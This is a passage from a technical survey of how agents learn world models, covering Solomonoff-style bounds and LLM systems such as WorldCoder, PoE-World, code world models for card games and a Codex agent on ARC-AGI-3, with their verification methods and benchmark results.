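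Random exploration soon makes κ large. The extended tiger problem has four actions, so a random policy performs any given sequence of four actions with probability 1/256. For a four-step episode, a planner that always chose that sequence would have κ = 256, and Suwandi's bound would be useful only if the training error were below about 0.003 bits. MC-AIXI-CTW still came close to optimal play in that problem. Its trees treat histories with the same recent bits alike, so experience from one history also improves predictions after others. The bound allows for a model whose error lies entirely in a single history.

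### Measuring the distance from the exact predictor

These experiments cannot measure η for the full Solomonoff mixture. An algorithm can approach the prior only from below, so a researcher can show that a network beats the best bound found so far, but has no general method for certifying that the network is within 0.01 bits of the exact predictor.

Suwandi suggests testing learned predictors on small, finite sets of finite-state environments, where a computer can calculate the exact mixture, the best policy and the coverage of every action. Such tests could show how close trained networks come to the worst cases in the theorems, though Suwandi notes that they could not prove anything about the universal setting.

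Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff's predictor. By Putnam's diagonal argument, no network that runs on a computer can be fully universal, because for each one there is a computable sequence that it fails to predict. A program that generates this sequence, if written out directly, includes all of the network's parameters, which may take millions of bits, so a test on randomly drawn short programs would almost certainly never include it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* cites a stronger conclusion by Sterkenburg, that no computable approximation can have any of the exact predictor's optimality properties.

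## Systems that write models as programs and replay their data

Some systems model the environment with a program instead of a trained network. A large language model writes the program. The system then runs it on recorded steps, compares its outputs with what happened, and sends any mismatches back to the language model, which repairs the program.

These programs are usually in Python, a general-purpose language in which it is easy to write Loop or the Goldbach program, so no algorithm can complete the replay test for every possible candidate. But the systems test only the programs that the language model writes, from a handful to several hundred per environment, and most of these probably resemble ordinary software.

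### WorldCoder

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an early agent of this kind. Its model consists of two Python functions, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the reward and whether the agent has reached its goal. The environments are deterministic, and the agent sees the whole state as a list of objects with positions. It can therefore check a model on one transition (a record of a state, an action and what followed) at a time.

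The agent works as follows:

1. It acts at random until it has recorded 10 transitions.
2. The language model GPT-4 receives a random sample of them and writes a program.
3. The agent runs the program on every recorded transition. The program passes only if it returns exactly the recorded state, reward and end-of-episode signal each time.
4. If the program fails, GPT-4 receives it again with some of the transitions it got wrong, and rewrites it. When there are several failed programs, the agent favours those that fit many transitions or have had few repairs.
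5. Once a program passes, the agent plans with it, acts, records the new transition and returns to line 3. On 5% of steps it acts at random instead.

The program must also be optimistic, meaning that some series of actions reaches a reward in the model. If the goal is to open a door with a key and the agent has never found the key, the model might predict a reward for touching it. The agent then goes to the key and learns whether the prediction was correct. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent explores in a similar way.

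Tang and colleagues prove that such an agent reaches its goal within

D · (K + 1)

actions, if the true environment is among the models and the agent always finds a program that meets both requirements. D is the greatest distance between any two states, counted in actions along the shortest route. K is the size of the largest set of transitions in which, for each one, some model gets only that one wrong. With D = 20 and K = 10, the bound is 220 actions.

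The bound is useful only for a narrow class of models. If every Python program counts as a model, K is at least the number of state-action pairs, because a program can be wrong about any one pair and right about the rest. The bound also requires a route from every state to every other state. Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, doesn't meet this requirement because a box pushed into a corner can never come out.

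WorldCoder built a working model of Sokoban from its first 50 actions. Reinforcement learning with neural networks took more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. ReAct, a method in which a language model reasons in words before choosing each action, solved only 15% of basic levels. GPT-4's training data almost certainly included Sokoban, so Tang and colleagues added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them. WorldCoder learned this rule too. It could not solve very hard levels, such as those with five or more boxes, but Tang and colleagues attribute this to the planner, not the model.

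### Keeping a program that contradicts some data

A system can also accept a program that gets some transitions wrong. Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, score each program by the average, over all recorded transitions, of

(state correct + reward correct + ending correct) / 3,

where each term is 1 or 0. The language model receives a written description of the environment. A tree search then decides whether to ask it for new code, for an improvement based on a wrong prediction, or for a bug fix. A program that crashes scores zero, but the search allows up to three attempts to fix it. When the limit on calls to the language model runs out, the system returns the program with the best score. Like the learners that may contradict their data, it can therefore end with a model that it knows to be wrong.

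Dainese and colleagues tested this method in 18 environments, using 10 recorded episodes for most of them, and compared it with their own version of WorldCoder. In the table, a planning score of 0 means performance equal to random play, and 1 means performance equal to that of the same planner using the true environment as its model.

| Actions | Language model | Accuracy | Planning score | WorldCoder's accuracy | WorldCoder's planning score |
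|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Llama 3, 50 calls | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Discrete | GPT-4 Turbo, 10 calls | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Continuous | Llama 3, 50 calls | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Continuous | GPT-4 Turbo, 10 calls | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The environments with continuous actions include simulated robots with complicated physics. For the two hardest of these, Llama 3 never produced a program that ran.

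Planning scores are lower than accuracies, often because a model misses the rare transitions that end an episode. Suppose five of 1,000 recorded transitions end in success with a reward. A model that gets the reward and the ending wrong in those five still has an accuracy of about 0.997, but a planner that uses it never finds a reward to aim for.

In a simplified version of a monster-fighting game, a model with an accuracy of 0.71 had a planning score of only 0.31. With 50 calls instead of 10, GPT-4 Turbo produced a model that matched every recorded transition and had a planning score of 1.

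### Many small programs instead of one

An exact test is too strict for environments that are noisy or whose physics no short program can reproduce. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores its model by the likelihood it assigns to the observed data. The model combines hundreds of small programs, each predicting only part of the next observation. One program might set a player's speed after a left press, and another might remove the player after contact with a skull.

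The system turns each prediction into a probability distribution with a peak at the predicted value, and adds noise so that no value has probability zero. It then multiplies the distributions, after raising each to the power of a weight:

P(next value) ∝ p₁^θ₁ · p₂^θ₂ · …

Suppose the possible speeds are −2, 0 and 2. Program 1 gives −2 a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, and has weight 1. Program 2 gives 0 a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, and has weight 0.5. The combined probabilities are about 0.68 for −2, 0.24 for 0 and 0.08 for 2.

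The system chooses the weights that make the recorded observations most likely, then deletes programs whose weight is below a threshold. A single wrong prediction therefore does not eliminate a program, but the system deletes programs that rarely help predict the observations.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on two Atari games. For each game, the system received a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, followed by at most 3,000 steps of practice. In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score is positive only if the player collects a key, which never happens in the demonstration. PPO is a standard method that trains a neural network by trial and error.

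| Agent | Pong | Pong with three balls | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 |

PoE-World learns from far less data than PPO but still loses at Pong. It works from objects identified by a separate program, not from the screen image. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adapt that program by hand to each game, so they tested only two.

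### Games with hidden cards

In a card game, a player's observations do not reveal the whole state. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, extend the replay test to such games. Their system works as follows:

1. It plays five complete games at random and records them.
2. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the rules and the recordings, and writes a program that lists legal moves and predicts states, observations and rewards.
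3. The system turns every recorded transition into tests. A test fails if the program crashes or its output differs from the record.
4. It picks a program to repair, favouring those that have passed many tests or had few repairs. Gemini receives the program with an error report from a failed test.
5. It stops when a program passes every test, or after 500 calls.

For five games without hidden information, including backgammon and two invented games, programs passed every test after an average of 2 to 17 calls. They were right on at least 99.9% of 10,000 new transitions.

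For five games with hidden information, Gemini also writes a function that guesses the hidden moves, such as which cards the dealer gave the opponent. The system checks a guess by running it through the model and comparing the resulting observations with the real ones. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) requires a similar function for such games.

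A successful guess also gives a lower bound on the model's likelihood. Suppose a dealer gives two players one card each from a jack, a queen and a king, and the agent holds the king. The guess that the opponent holds the queen fits this observation. The model gives that deal a probability of 1/6, so the likelihood of holding the king is at least 1/6. Its true value is 1/3, because the opponent may also hold the jack. As with programs that toss coins, each further explanation the agent finds can raise the bound.

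The test is weaker when the recordings never reveal the hidden cards. In a bargaining game recorded this way, the guesses fitted all the training observations but only 67% of new ones. Gin rummy has complicated scoring, and no program for it passed all the tests within 500 calls, even when the recordings revealed everything. The agent forfeited 94% of its gin rummy games against a planner with the true rules.

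In an invented game called Hand of War, the agent lost more often than it won against an opponent that moved at random, even though its models correctly predicted about 98% of new transitions. With a different method for guessing the hidden state, it won about 60% of these games, and its accuracy on transitions hardly changed. The guesses therefore seem to have mattered more here than the rules in the model.

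The agent beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played directly from the same rules and recordings, in nine of the ten games. Many of the agent's wins were forfeits, including all 200 backgammon games and 189 of 200 games of a chess variant.

### Executable models of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to the agent's prompt in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), every attempt at a level starts from the same state and the same actions always have the same results, so the games are well suited to replay.

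In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) gave the ARC-AGI-3 games to Codex, an OpenAI program that uses a language model to write and run code. The agent starts with nearly empty Python files for the rules, the state and the planner. It is instructed to run a verifier after every change to the world model, to check that the model reproduces all the recorded observations.

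A second program tests the model while carrying out plans. After each action, it compares the frame the model predicted with the frame the game displays. At the first difference, it stops, saves both frames, and leaves the agent to repair the model before acting again. The agent can bypass this program, though it is instructed not to ignore a mismatch.

Rodionov also repeatedly asks the agent to simplify its code by replacing special cases with general rules. This is a practical substitute for preferring short programs. The system does not measure the length of its models or search for the shortest one. Finding the shortest model is intractable even for finite automata.

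Each agent played each of the 25 public games once, with at most about 1,500 actions per level. The score compares how many actions the agent took with how many people need.

| Language model | Games fully solved | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8 of 25 | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 25 | 58.1% |

The results varied widely. On one game, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and the stronger GPT-5.5 scored 58%. On another, GPT-5.4 solved four of six levels and GPT-5.5 solved none. Rodionov had not yet tested the agent on the benchmark's private games.

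The results also do not show how much the executable model contributes, because they include no comparison with an agent that lacks one. In earlier trials, simpler agents seemed to do about as well, but Rodionov excluded those trials because flaws in the test setup could have let agents look up outside information.

### Where time runs out

The systems avoid the undecidable test in different ways.

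| System | What counts as agreement | How it avoids waiting for a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Exact match on every transition | Tests only programs that the language model writes |
| Dainese and colleagues | Share of predictions that match | Keeps the best program after 10 or 50 calls |
| Piriyakulkij and colleagues | Likelihood | Combines small, simple programs and deletes the least useful |
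| Lehrach and colleagues | Share of tests passed | Stops after at most 500 calls |
| Rodionov | Exact match on every frame | Limits actions and restarts an agent that stalls |

The method descriptions in these papers give no time limit for candidate programs during replay, and no figure for how often a time limit rejected a correct model. A system that runs arbitrary Python needs a time limit because an endless loop, unlike a crash, produces no error message that the language model could use to repair the program.

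Slow models are probably a minor problem in these environments, because the rules take little computation. Dainese and colleagues timed their finished models at about 0.0001 seconds per step or less. At that speed, replaying 1,000 transitions takes a tenth of a second, so a ten-second limit would reject a correct model only if it ran about 100 times slower. These times are for models that the search kept, so they do not show how long the rejected ones ran.

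Running time matters more for planning. Lehrach and colleagues' agent simulates 1,000 futures before each move and, in most games, plays ten random games from every new position it reaches. If each random game lasts 20 moves, one decision takes about 200,000 model steps, or 20 seconds at 10,000 steps per second.

Rodionov reports a practical version of the halting problem in the agent itself. Codex sometimes kept running without visible progress, so the controlling program ended the process and started a new one, up to ten times per game. Rodionov attributes these freezes to the software that runs the agent, not to the models the agent wrote.

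Limits on the language model's work had a larger effect. Of the ten games that GPT-5.5 did not finish, three ended at the action limit and seven ended because of interruptions such as service outages or OpenAI subscription limits. Some of those runs might have succeeded with more time.

The errors the researchers discuss have other causes, including rare endings, complicated scoring rules and hidden cards. Rodionov suspects that the ARC-AGI-3 agent commits too early to a wrong model and keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives.

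### Models that fit the record and differ elsewhere

A model that reproduces every recorded transition may be wrong about actions the agent has not tried. Suppose a deterministic environment has 251 states and four actions, which makes 1,004 state-action pairs, and the record covers all but four of them. Each missing pair could lead to any of the 251 states, so about four billion different transition tables fit the record perfectly.

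The language model chooses among such models using its training and any written description. In one experiment, Dainese and colleagues recorded ten episodes of the monster-fighting game that all ended in failure. The resulting program still correctly predicted the reward for winning, because the description explained how to win, a rule that replaying those episodes could not have tested.

If the description omits a rule, replay may not reveal it. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines the test that Lehrach and colleagues use and concludes that accuracy on randomly played games does not guarantee that a model is good enough to play with. Suppose a rule applies in one of every 1,000 transitions under random play. A record of 100 transitions has a 90% chance of containing no example. Even in a test with 10,000 transitions, a model that always gets this rule wrong would be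 about 99.9% accurate. A planner or a skilled opponent may steer the game towards positions where the rule applies.

Lehrach and colleagues' results for backgammon may be an example. The models predicted 99.93% of new transitions correctly, but the agent that planned with them lost to the same planner using the true rules in 92 of 100 games when it moved first and 93 of 100 when it moved second. The paper's text describes the two agents as similarly good in every game, which these figures contradict. The figures do not prove that errors in the models caused the losses.

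More random data would reveal a rare rule only slowly. Rodionov suggests choosing actions whose results could prove the current model wrong, or letting several agents build separate models while only one acts in the game. On the two-button machine, an agent that had written both model A and model B could see that they predict different results for three right presses in a row, and try that sequence. If none of its programs contained that rule, they would all predict the same result, and the agent would have no reason to run the test.
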